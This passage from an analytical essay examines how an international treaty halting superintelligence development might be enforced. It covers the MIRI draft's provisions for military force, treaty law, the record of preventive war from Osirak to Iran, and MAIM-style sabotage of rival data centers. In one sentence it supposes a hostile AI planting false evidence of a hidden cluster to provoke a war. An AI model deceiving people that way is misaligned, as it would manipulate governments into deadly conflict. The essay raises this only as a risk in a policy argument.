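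The Executive Council reviews every protective action afterwards. If it finds an attack was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly aimed, it can penalize the attacker, for example by calling for sanctions. But the Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The review could restrain a middle-sized member, such as Israel or India if they joined, but could hardly restrain the two countries best able to carry out a strike. A non-signatory bombed by mistake could not bring a complaint itself, although a member could raise the matter. Bostrom thought the attackers in his imagined strike might owe compensation to the people they harmed, but the draft has no provision for compensation.

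Members also promise not to retaliate against a "measured" protective action or treat it as aggression. Read literally, this means that if the United States destroyed a hidden cluster in China, China would have agreed in advance not to retaliate. It is hard to believe that any great power would keep that promise. Scher and colleagues mention a less violent arrangement, in which American and Chinese officials install switches that let each country permanently shut off the other's clusters. Non-signatories would have neither the switches nor any duty not to retaliate, so the treaty does the least to prevent escalation with them, even though they are the states its members are most likely to use force against.

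### Why the threat is in writing

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a treaty could leave the threat of force unstated, as similar agreements often do. They include it because they think the whole system depends on deterrence, which has to work even on a government that wrongly expects superintelligence to benefit it. Stating the threat also lets them attach conditions to it. If the treaty never mentioned force, its members might still bomb another country, but the treaty would not prohibit regime change or require them to publish a statement.

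This is a good argument if states would use force anyway, but it is weaker if some would otherwise have hesitated, because Article XII also gives a government a justification for using force and a promise that other members won't object.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky gives further reasons for spelling out enforcement. He wanted people to understand that this treaty, unlike some, could not exist only on paper. He also expected that if he didn't say somebody might have to enforce the ban, critics would call him naive for overlooking it. He cites a view among historians that Hitler invaded Poland in 1939 partly because he read Britain's warnings himself, without professional diplomats to explain them, and mistook their politeness for weakness. He writes that a similar misunderstanding may have led Saddam Hussein to invade Kuwait in 1990.

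In both of his examples the forbidden act was an invasion, and nobody could doubt whether it had happened. A government that owns a data center can't be sure what foreign intelligence services believe is going on inside. With numerical limits on chips and training, the government at least knows what the others are looking for, but that doesn't help if it has stayed within the limits and can't prove it.

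### States that did not consent

Under Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not joined it unless that state consents. Yudkowsky has acknowledged this limit.

Article XII treats a non-signatory's work as a "violation" of the treaty, but a state can't violate rules it never accepted. The members can promise not to punish one another for attacking a non-signatory, but they can't remove that state's protection under the UN Charter, which prohibits threatening or using force against other states and takes precedence over conflicting treaties. In practice, a lawful strike on a non-signatory would need Security Council authorization or a valid claim of self-defense. The draft invokes self-defense, and whether that claim holds depends largely on how imminent the danger is.

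The coalition also cannot solve this problem by threatening to attack outsiders unless they sign. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if other states obtained it by threatening or using force in breach of the Charter. If North Korea signed because the coalition had threatened to bomb it, its signature would have no legal effect. The article does not prohibit governments from using trade and aid to win signatures, which they regularly do.

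Even members would give up more control than usual. Amendments take effect as soon as the Executive Council agrees on them, so a small country could be bound by new obligations it had no vote on. It could leave only after giving 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it would remain a possible target. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the duty to give up hardware goes beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. They intend it to reduce the need for force against the departing country, and they worry that if one country left to race for superintelligence, others might follow.

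#### What existing agreements allow

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, forbids members to help other countries get nuclear weapons and requires safeguards on the nuclear material they export. It doesn't authorize anyone to attack a state for staying out. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed and built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Defenders of an AI treaty have pointed out that the test came 21 years after North Korea joined, so the agreement may have slowed even a very determined government. Scher and colleagues consider delay insufficient when a single failure could be fatal.

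The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is weaker still and has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, and members may not help anyone else obtain the weapons, but the convention provides for no action against a country merely for not joining. Defenders of the TIME essay were probably right that members would react if an outsider openly built such weapons, but the convention would not authorize them to use force. The worst known breach was by a founding member, the Soviet Union, which ran a secret program with tens of thousands of employees until the early 1990s. Western intelligence missed it for most of that time.

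Chapter VII of the UN Charter lets the Security Council bind states that have joined no special treaty, because every UN member has agreed to carry out the Council's decisions. If the Council finds a threat to international peace, it can impose sanctions, and if it considers those inadequate, it can authorize force, as it did in 1990 to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. It can also make general rules. In 2004 it ordered all states, whether or not they belonged to the relevant treaties, to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. In principle it could ban large training runs everywhere in the same way.

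Scher and colleagues cite UN Security Council Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, as a precedent for acting against a state that has left a treaty. The precedent only partly supports them, because the Council's authority came from the UN Charter, which North Korea had accepted when it joined the UN in 1991. The resolution also did not authorize force, and North Korea continued testing.

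A LessWrong commenter argued that military action would be legal if all the great powers backed an AI ban and the Security Council supervised how they applied it. That seems right, and it would answer most of the objection about consent. But a resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France, so the Council could not authorize a strike on any of those five or on a country that one of them protected. Yudkowsky wanted a coalition that could go ahead even if Russia refused to join, and Russia would presumably veto any action against itself. Under the draft, members would try appealing to the Council first but could still attack after a veto.

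People who think superintelligence would kill everyone can reply, without relying on treaty law, that a state that never agreed to the ban is still risking everyone else's lives without their consent. Yudkowsky compares this to a product. Customers may decide for themselves whether to use a product that endangers only them, but if it kills people on the other side of the planet, countries have to settle the matter between them. This is a strong reason to think that a state's refusal to sign doesn't settle the matter, but it doesn't show that the frightened states may decide alone how to respond.

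### Two ultimatums

To illustrate how enforcement would work, Yudkowsky imagines that North Korea, which he credits with around 50 nuclear bombs, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data center. He says diplomats should tell its government, "You are terrifying the United States and China", and warn that conventional weapons will destroy the site unless it shuts down. If North Korea refuses, the allies should destroy it. He doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, since that "wouldn't end well for them". But he would accept the risk, because he thinks it would be insane to let fear of those weapons "shatter a setup that protects all life on Earth".

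In 2023, the forum critic who raised the Ugandan example had already imagined the roles reversed. In this scenario, Xi Jinping becomes convinced that AI is about to destroy humanity and gives the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, or China will launch airstrikes on data centers in Silicon Valley. The critic put the chance that Washington would comply below 1 percent. American officials would think China was probably bluffing, and they would expect that giving in would invite more demands from China and other countries. They might speed up AI research to defend themselves, cut corners on safety, and move their data centers out of reach. When the six months ran out, China would have to back down or risk a nuclear war, and AI would be no safer either way.

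A calculation shows how both predictions could be right. Let G be what a government expects to gain by keeping its data center if no strike comes, and L what it expects to lose if one does. Let C be what it expects to lose by giving in, including through further demands that might follow, and s the chance it assigns to a strike. Defiance is worth (1 − s) × G − s × L, and compliance is worth −C. The government will defy the threat if s is less than (G + C) / (G + L).

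Suppose G is 10 and L is 30. If C, the harm from giving in, is 5, the government complies once it thinks a strike is more than 37.5 percent likely. If C is 20, it holds out until it thinks a strike is more than 75 percent likely. If C is larger than L, no threat works. A superpower would lose a lot by publicly obeying a rival, and it would also doubt that the rival dared to attack. North Korea would have more reason to believe a joint threat from the United States and China, its main trading partner. But it has put up with decades of sanctions for the sake of its weapons, so its leaders may think giving in would hurt them far more than outsiders assume.

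The two demands also differ in whether the country making them accepts the same limits. In the critic's example, China says nothing about closing its own laboratories, so compliance would give it the lead. The MIRI draft would stop American and Chinese training before anyone threatened a third country, which should leave that country with less to lose by giving in. Publishing the limits in advance should also help, because the target can see where the demands end. The critic answered that a treaty changes nothing if a nuclear-armed country refuses to join and can't be persuaded, since its members can then only issue the ultimatum. The critic underestimates the effect of equal treatment but is right about a state that still refuses.

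Fear of AI could change the result more than any threat. A government that came to believe its own data center might kill its citizens would close it without an ultimatum. The critic similarly argued that a world frightened enough to risk nuclear war could afford to spend trillions on safety research, and could cut off a rogue country's internet access and chip supply. The MIRI plan already includes many of these measures before force. The remaining dispute is over a government that isn't frightened and already has its chips, and Article XII exists mainly for that case.

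Another critic, on LessWrong, doubted that anyone would believe the threat. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Ukraine gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory in return for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022, and no outside army came to defend it. The critic thought great powers habitually announce firm commitments and then retreat from part of them. A commenter replied that other countries had sent Ukraine extensive military aid and would have done far more had they thought the war could end humanity. The commenter may be right, but a government deciding whether to defy the coalition would have to judge whether foreign leaders sincerely feared for their own lives, and it could easily guess wrong.

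The accused country might also be innocent. The forum critic suggested that an AI that wanted to harm humanity could plant false evidence of a hidden cluster in a nuclear-armed country and let the coalition start the war. A hostile intelligence service could do the same. Before the 2003 invasion, Iraq could not satisfy its accusers by giving up weapons it didn't have. A country accused of hiding a data center that doesn't exist would be in the same position, unless it let inspectors look wherever they liked.

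### How far diplomacy had gone by December 2026

No government has proposed anything like the MIRI draft. The closest contact so far between the two countries meant to lead it, the United States and China, came out of a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026. AFP's report in New Vision, *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026), described the summit as "short on breakthroughs". The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel through which each country could tell the other about incidents. The agreement is less ambitious than the name suggests, since "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both countries' versions, and the Chinese one just says "AI".

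US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the plans on 10 November, before another meeting between the two presidents in Shenzhen. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models and to warn each other of serious incidents. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to keep America's lead. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. A week after the speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

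Other governments have sought wider agreements. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera. A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks.

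None of these initiatives provides for force against anyone, whether or not they sign. Scher and colleagues never expected governments to adopt the whole treaty at once. Their plan starts with transparency and confidence-building measures, and a working incident channel between Washington and Beijing would qualify. The later stages require both countries to halt their own most advanced training, which neither has offered to do so far.

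## Preventive war and its record

The MIRI draft treats an attack on a forbidden AI project as self-defense. Whether that is right depends on the old distinction between pre-emptive and preventive war. A state fights a pre-emptive war when it strikes an enemy who is about to attack, and a preventive war when it strikes because of a danger that may arise later. In *The Preventive Use of Force*, Buchanan and Keohane (2004) define preventive force as military action against harm that is neither happening nor imminent. They admit that "imminent" is somewhat vague. People usually apply it when missiles are already in the air or an army has mobilized with apparently hostile intent. In June 1967 Israel destroyed Egypt's air force on the ground while Egyptian troops were massing near the border, and many people regard that strike as pre-emptive.

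Governments tend to describe preventive war as preemption, which sounds milder. In September 2002 the George W. Bush administration announced that the United States would act "preemptively" even when the time and place of an enemy's attack were uncertain. Shue (2005) points out in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation* that this was a policy of preventive war, mislabeled as preemption.

A strike on an unfinished data center is preventive by any of these definitions. Before anyone comes to harm, workers have to finish the building and install the chips, developers have to train a system, and the system has to prove dangerous and impossible to control. In an ordinary preventive war, the attacker fears what an enemy will one day choose to do, whereas Yudkowsky mainly fears an accident caused by developers who expect their system to obey them.

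### Self-defense and the last chance to act

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the use of force. Apart from force that the Security Council authorizes, the only exception is Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". On a strict reading, a state must wait until it is attacked. Many lawyers accept a slightly wider right, citing the dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, wrote afterwards that the need for such an act must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

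Buchanan and Keohane treat preventive force as illegal without the Security Council's approval and legal with it, which they say is the view of most authorities. Posner and Sykes (2004) describe the law in much the same way in *Optimal War and Jus Ad Bellum*, but they use a model of how states decide to use force to argue that the law should sometimes allow earlier action against "rogue" states. Few governments have openly taken up this proposal to change the law.

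These rules require an attack to be imminent mainly because an attack that is minutes away is almost certain to come and leaves no time for anything but force. Superintelligence is a hard case because it might kill everyone without warning, so waiting for a visible sign of danger could mean losing the chance to stop it. Some lawyers already apply the requirement more loosely to terrorism. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed that governments deciding whether a terrorist attack is imminent should also consider how likely they are to get another chance to stop it. The British government endorsed the idea in 2017.

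This helps the case for striking data centers less than it seems to. Construction is hardly ever the last chance to act, because the coalition could still strike once the building was complete or when the chips arrived. Yudkowsky thinks a laboratory might cross the danger threshold without noticing, so the last safe moment may be the start of training. That could still be a year after the builders pour the concrete. Striking earlier requires a further reason, for example that the owners are about to put the chips in a bunker.

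Another problem is that a training run is not an armed attack, even if it ends in catastrophe. The legal excuse of necessity fits an accident better because it covers dangers that nobody intends. Lawyers' usual example is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that Britain bombed to burn its oil after it ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. In a 1997 case about a dam on the Danube, the International Court of Justice accepted that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is already certain and inevitable, but it rejected Hungary's plea because the environmental harm Hungary feared was too uncertain. Someone as sure of doom as Yudkowsky would think the danger from AI meets this test, but a court would want proof that other informed people accept. Most lawyers also think necessity can never excuse aggression against another state.

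### Judging wars one at a time or by a rule

Several philosophers have argued that states may morally strike first in somewhat more cases than the Charter allows. Walzer, whose exception for supreme emergencies concerned attacks on civilians, thought Webster's test for striking first was too strict, but he also rejected the wars that European rulers fought to preserve the balance of power. In his view, a state may strike first if its opponent has shown a clear intent to injure it and is actively preparing to do so, and if waiting would greatly increase the danger. His example was Israel in 1967.

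A rogue data center might satisfy the requirements about preparation and delay, but a government that builds one to cure diseases or get rich has no intent to injure anyone. A defender of the strike could reply that hostile intent matters only as evidence that harm is coming, and that for AI the evidence comes from computer science instead. But in Walzer's theory, intent also helps determine whether a state has lost its right not to be attacked. A state loses that right through what it does or threatens to do to others, and a sincere mistake about the safety of its own machine may not be enough.

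In *Preventive War*, Luban (2004) asks what would happen if states generally followed a given rule about war. He rejects a general permission for preventive war but defends a limited one against rogue states, by which he means violent, militaristic states that are building up the power to do harm. A peaceful democracy that ran a rogue data center would not be a rogue state in this sense. Luban also excludes threats whose gravity does not come from the target's deliberate acts, because a doctrine covering them would justify too many wars. That seems to exclude AI accidents, although Luban was not writing about AI. A government that knew the danger and built the system anyway would be a harder case.

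The distinction between rules and single acts is useful to anyone who judges actions by their results. In *Consequentialism for beginners*, John Q (2004) applied it to an argument by the American judge Richard Posner, who had used a small numerical example to defend what he called pre-emptive war. John Q broadly agrees with Posner that consequences decide what is right, but separates the consequences of one war from those of a general rule such as "don't engage in pre-emptive wars". A strike can look worthwhile on its own figures even though the world would be much worse if every government made such calculations.

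### When both sides may strike first

Shue describes how that world would work, using the economist Thomas Schelling's argument about nuclear deterrence. Suppose a state would lose 60 in a war if it attacked first and 100 if its rival did. It should then attack if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 60 percent. If everyone respects a rule against striking first, both sides might put that chance at 5 percent and wait. But if each announces that it will strike any country that looks dangerous, each has more reason to fear the other, and knows that the other has more reason to fear it, so both estimates rise. If they pass 60 percent, both sides have a reason to attack, and either could honestly call it self-defense. Fuhrmann writes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that in 1984 India was considering a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta while Pakistani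 officials considered attacking nuclear sites in India.

Shue makes an exception for terrorists who want to kill as many people as possible whatever anyone else does. Threats can't make them more hostile, so the spiral doesn't start. An uncontrolled superintelligence might be like that too, but the government that owns the data center is not. That government can respond to the threat by arming, hiding its chips or striking first, and the coalition's aircraft would have to get past its defenses.

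In the passage Shue quotes, Luban worries partly that rivals can't predict each other's calculations of risk. The MIRI draft's published limits make attacks easier to predict than they were under the Bush doctrine, though each member still judges the evidence of a breach for itself. Other countries could also copy the principle without the limits. A state that feared a neighbor's virus laboratory could argue that it, too, had only one chance to act and that an engineered disease might kill everyone.

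### Making the attacker answer for it

Dipert, a philosopher writing after the invasion of Iraq, thinks a few preventive wars could be justified, depending on what the attacker is in a position to know. Buchanan and Keohane propose institutions to make governments honest about what they know. A state that wants to use preventive force would have to make a contract with a diverse group of other states and present its evidence to the Security Council. It would also have to agree in advance to let an impartial body examine the results, and would face sanctions if its claims proved false or its force disproportionate. States that opposed the action would also be accountable for what they said, so they would face consequences for blocking a necessary strike. If the Council refused, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar procedures.

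They anticipate that a powerful state might promise compensation and then not pay, so they propose making it deposit assets beforehand, as the United States and Iran did when they settled the hostage crisis in 1981. They also suggest that the Council could treat votes on the review as procedural, since vetoes don't apply to procedural votes.

The MIRI draft also includes a review, but the United States or China could block a finding against itself, and nobody owes compensation for a mistake. Adopting the deposit and the rule on vetoes would improve the draft considerably. The coalition of democracies is less useful because it would leave out China, and the plan could hardly work without China.

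A deeper difficulty is that a review may be unable to establish whether a strike was necessary. After the invasion of Iraq, investigators could search the country for weapons. After a strike on a data center, they could count the chips in the rubble and check whether the site had broken the limits, but nobody knows how to tell whether a system that was never trained would have killed everyone. The attackers could therefore be wrong about the danger without anyone finding out, even if they were right about the breach. And if states blocked a strike that really was necessary, nobody would survive to penalize them.

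### Bertrand Russell and the Soviet bomb

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its leaders knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build them. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrote in 1946 that if the United States were realistic, it would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before that country became a threat. The mathematician John von Neumann also favored striking early.

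The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, now remembered as a campaigner against nuclear weapons, was a surprising advocate of preventive war. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous atomic work and no country could veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union refused. Russell wanted the West to press Moscow to accept international control, by threatening war if necessary, and he expected Moscow to give way. In a private letter of May 1948 he predicted that a war would ruin Western Europe, and added, "Even at such a price, I think war would be worth while." That November, newspapers reported that he had called for war in a speech. He replied that he had only urged the democracies to be ready for war and to make this clear to Moscow. He later denied ever having supported preventive war, but in 1959 he told a BBC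 interviewer that it was "entirely true" that he had, explaining that "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called".

Yudkowsky's position is similar in outline to Russell's. It includes an offer of international control, an open threat, a hope that the other side will give in, and a willingness to go ahead if it doesn't. President Truman rejected preventive war, the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, and there has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since. A war in 1948 would have killed a great many people to prevent a catastrophe that has not happened. That doesn't prove Russell's fear was foolish, because the world came close to nuclear war at least once, in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and only people in a world that survived can call the fear exaggerated.

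But Russell underrated the possibility that two hostile nuclear powers could deter each other for decades. Yudkowsky would say that superintelligence leaves no such way out. Deterrence worked because Soviet leaders wanted to live and their bombs stayed under human control, and he expects neither to be true of a superintelligence. He may be right, but Russell, despite his brilliance, was wrongly certain that the only choices were war now or something worse later.

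### Osirak

Yudkowsky's own precedent is Israel's air raid of 7 June 1981 on Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad. France had supplied the reactor for peaceful purposes, and it was under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to Fuhrmann. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and brought about another Holocaust. His government also argued that this was the last chance to act, because the reactor would soon contain fuel and bombing it then could spread radioactive material over Baghdad. In Resolution 487 the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter and stated that Iraq was entitled to redress, but it imposed no sanctions. Osirak therefore shows that a state can carry out such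 an attack and suffer little for it, but it is a poor precedent for claiming that such an attack is lawful.

For years many officials also thought the raid had worked. Dick Cheney, the US defense secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the pilots for making his job easier. But Braut-Hegghammer, using new Iraqi sources, concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack set off a secret weapons program that had not existed before. It also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, the country was on the threshold of being able to build a bomb. Her summary for policymakers, the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq had meant to use Osirak to learn skills it would need if it later obtained a more suitable reactor without inspectors, not to make plutonium for weapons there.

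This is only one case, and nobody can know what Iraq would have done without the raid. It was fighting a long war with Iran and might have started a weapons program anyway. But the raid clearly didn't end Iraq's nuclear ambitions, and it moved the work from a building that inspectors visited to places that foreign intelligence services didn't know about.

### Sixteen attacks

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) provides the broadest evidence. It examines whether 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007 delayed the target's ability to build a bomb, looking separately at peacetime strikes and wartime raids. The peacetime strikes caused a modest delay, while the wartime raids were less effective, often because the attackers missed or did not know where the important sites were.

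The wartime cases show how much persistence it can take to stop a nuclear program by force. British commandos failed to destroy a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany in 1942, and hundreds of bombs dropped a year later set production back by only a few months. In 1944 saboteurs had to sink a ferry to stop the Germans from taking the heavy water away. In 1991 American bombers badly damaged some Iraqi nuclear plants but did not hit others, partly because they didn't know about them.

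Only two of the 16 attacks took place in peacetime, the Osirak raid and Israel's destruction of a Syrian reactor in 2007, so the finding about peacetime is weaker than the total suggests. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities*, explain that these two went comparatively well because both countries had concentrated their work at one site and depended on foreign suppliers. After the Osirak raid, France refused to help Iraq's nuclear program any further, which probably slowed it as much as the bombing did.

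Kreps and Fuhrmann also found that strikes work best long before a threat is imminent, which is when international law gives them the least support. A government that waits until the danger is obvious can justify an attack more easily, but the attack is more likely to fail.

Governments have often considered such attacks and then held back. President Kennedy's advisers discussed using tactical nuclear weapons or Taiwanese saboteurs against China's program in the early 1960s. The Soviet Union seriously considered bombing Chinese nuclear sites in 1969, when China already had the bomb. Fuhrmann and Kreps' *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, a statistical study of strikes and near-strikes from 1941 to 2000, found that fear of retaliation or foreign condemnation did not generally deter attackers who felt seriously threatened. But it did matter in some cases. Fuhrmann reports that India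 spared Kahuta partly because it feared condemnation, and that George W. Bush turned down an Israeli request to bomb the Syrian reactor because of the likely "blowback".

Fuhrmann's survey includes only one attack on the nuclear sites of a country that already had nuclear weapons. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor and missed by a long way. The record therefore offers almost no guidance on a raid on a data center in a nuclear-armed state, the strike that most alarmed readers of the TIME essay.

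### Iraq, 2003

After the 1991 war, Western governments were shocked to learn how far Iraq's secret nuclear program had got. Partly because analysts had missed that program, they wrongly assumed a decade later that Iraq was hiding another. Iraq was buying aluminum tubes for rockets, but the CIA concluded that they were for uranium centrifuges. An informant code-named Curveball made up a story about mobile biological weapons laboratories. UN inspectors returned in November 2002 and found no sign of a revived nuclear program, but the United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, before the inspections were complete. Investigators then found neither an active nuclear program nor stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. In 2005 a presidential commission concluded that American intelligence had been "dead wrong" in almost all its prewar judgments about these weapons.

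The invaders had years of satellite photographs, defectors and earlier inspections, and still got the basic facts wrong. Buchanan and Keohane thought the affair would make the next government that asked for a preventive war harder to believe. The American Interest's *The Future of Preemption* (2005) went further and judged that an American consensus for another such war would be "close to impossible", which looked right for about twenty years.

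### Iran, 2025 and 2026

On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign against Iran, and American aircraft joined in on 22 June. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three uranium-enrichment plants known to be operating, as Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*. Judged by damage to buildings, the campaign was far more successful than most of the wartime raids in the earlier data.

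The bombing did much worse at controlling nuclear material. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since. The IAEA's estimate that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium dates from the day the bombing started, and the agency can't establish the stockpile's current size or location, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Experts told Ynetnews that with further processing it might be enough for up to ten bombs (*Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*, 2026). Iran had also declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began first. In November 2026 the agency still didn't know the plant's exact location or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly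 concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

Eight months after the first campaign, on 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel started a much larger war, launching hundreds of air strikes and killing Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The American aims included regime change and preventing an Iranian bomb. The attackers hit nuclear sites again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran responded with missiles and drones against American allies and blocked the Strait of Hormuz, which caused a worldwide fuel crisis. At least 9,000 people have died across the region.

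In July, US intelligence analysts judged that the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). By late August, Washington was moving from bombing to economic pressure and the nuclear question was unresolved, as Ben Ari (2026) described in *Six months into Iran war, nuclear threat remains, Hormuz is disrupted*. In September, new alarm arose about a site called Pickaxe Mountain, which President Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike, according to Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026). By November, the two governments were negotiating quietly, but another round of fighting was still possible, Salem (2026) reported in *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*.

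Some strategists think the bombing will deter other countries from seeking nuclear weapons. Matthew Kroenig argued after the 2025 strikes that leaders around the world must now expect an illegal weapons program to end in a confrontation with the Pentagon. The Hill's *Trump's bombs won't solve the nuclear proliferation problem* rejects this view. The Center for a New American Security warned the same month, in *What's Making Some Countries Daydream About Nukes Again?* (2025), that the attack might lead to the Iranian bomb it was meant to prevent. It is too early to say who is right, and with the uranium missing, outsiders can't tell whether Iran is closer to a bomb than it was before the first strike.

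### Data centers as targets

The largest data centers are more like Osirak than like Iran's program. A site with 100,000 H100s draws well over 100 megawatts, and satellites can see the building and its cooling equipment. Most countries that might build one would depend on foreign chips, as Iraq depended on France. A coalition would therefore be unlikely to repeat the mistake of 2003 and attack over a giant cluster that didn't exist. It could more easily misjudge a cluster's purpose, although an undeclared cluster would violate the MIRI draft whatever its purpose.

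But chips are almost as easy to move as uranium. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so the servers for 10,000 chips would weigh about 160 tonnes and fit in about eight large trucks. If the coalition first tried diplomacy and sanctions, as the draft normally requires, the owners would have months to empty the building.

The time needed to rebuild would depend mostly on the chips too. In 2024 xAI got a cluster of 100,000 of them running in Memphis in about four months, so a country with chips in reserve might recover from a strike within a year. A country that had lost its chips and couldn't buy more might never recover. In that case the export ban would be the main obstacle to rebuilding, as France's refusal was after Osirak.

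Better training methods would also make each new target smaller. If the computing power needed for a given system falls threefold every year, as in an estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a project that needed 100,000 chips before a strike would need about 11,000 two years later and about 1,200 after four. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a cluster of 100,000 chips, but they are unsure about clusters of 1,000. Nuclear programs have no close equivalent, since the amount of uranium needed for a bomb doesn't fall at a similar rate. A modest delay of the kind Kreps and Fuhrmann found could therefore leave the coalition with a harder problem, unless it also slowed down research.

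Because trained AI systems are easy to copy, a preventive strike is even harder to time. DeepSeek-V3 consists of 671 billion numbers, which fit on a portable drive. Once developers have trained a system, they can send copies to other countries in a few hours, and bombing a data center would then leave those copies intact. A strike can prevent a dangerous system from existing only if it comes before training ends, when the evidence that the system would be dangerous is weakest.

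The target's reaction would depend on what its leaders believe. Iraq wanted a bomb more after the Osirak raid because a bomb would deter another raid. A government that thought superintelligence would protect it might likewise respond by working faster and in secret. A government that shared the coalition's fear would have no such motive, but it would probably have closed the site without a raid.

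The loss of inspections in Iran may be the most important warning for an AI treaty. The MIRI draft relies on inspectors at every declared site in every member country. A member that lost one data center to an airstrike could shut inspectors out of all the others, and the coalition would then know less about that country's chips than it did before the attack.

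## Threats of sabotage between rival states

A state could also threaten a rival's data centers without a treaty to enforce. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that great powers would do this to protect themselves. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang was then running Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They called the standoff they expected Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name imitates mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could answer a nuclear attack by destroying the attacker.

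If a state builds superintelligence and loses control of it, a rival state is in as much danger as everyone else. If the first state keeps control, it may be able to disarm its rival or dictate terms to it. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, the forum post that presented the paper, also describes this second outcome as a "direct threat to the survival of its peers". The rival therefore has a reason to stop the project whether or not it believes anyone can control a superintelligence.

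Hendrycks and his co-authors expect such a state to begin with espionage, to learn what its rival is building and how far along it is. The state would then turn to covert sabotage, using insiders or hackers to spoil training runs in ways that may look like technical faults. After that, it might move to open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, and finally to physical attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that no state will escalate far, because a government that expects sabotage has little reason to race.

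The threat works only if the rival can see the project, can damage it, and would rather risk a fight than let it finish. The leading state also has to believe all this. The rival must also act before the project is finished. Suppose it needs four months to notice the project, two to decide what to do and one to carry out the sabotage. Seven months is enough if the dangerous system takes two years to build. But if AI systems take over the research and do it ten times as fast, the same work takes about ten weeks and the sabotage comes too late. Hendrycks and his co-authors consider AI research done by AI the most destabilizing kind of project, partly for this reason.

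*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments make clear which AI projects would provoke a response, and that they prepare cyberattacks that could disable a project so they needn't use missiles. It also calls for building large data centers far from cities, to limit deaths in an attack, and for inspections to reassure rivals about harmless projects.

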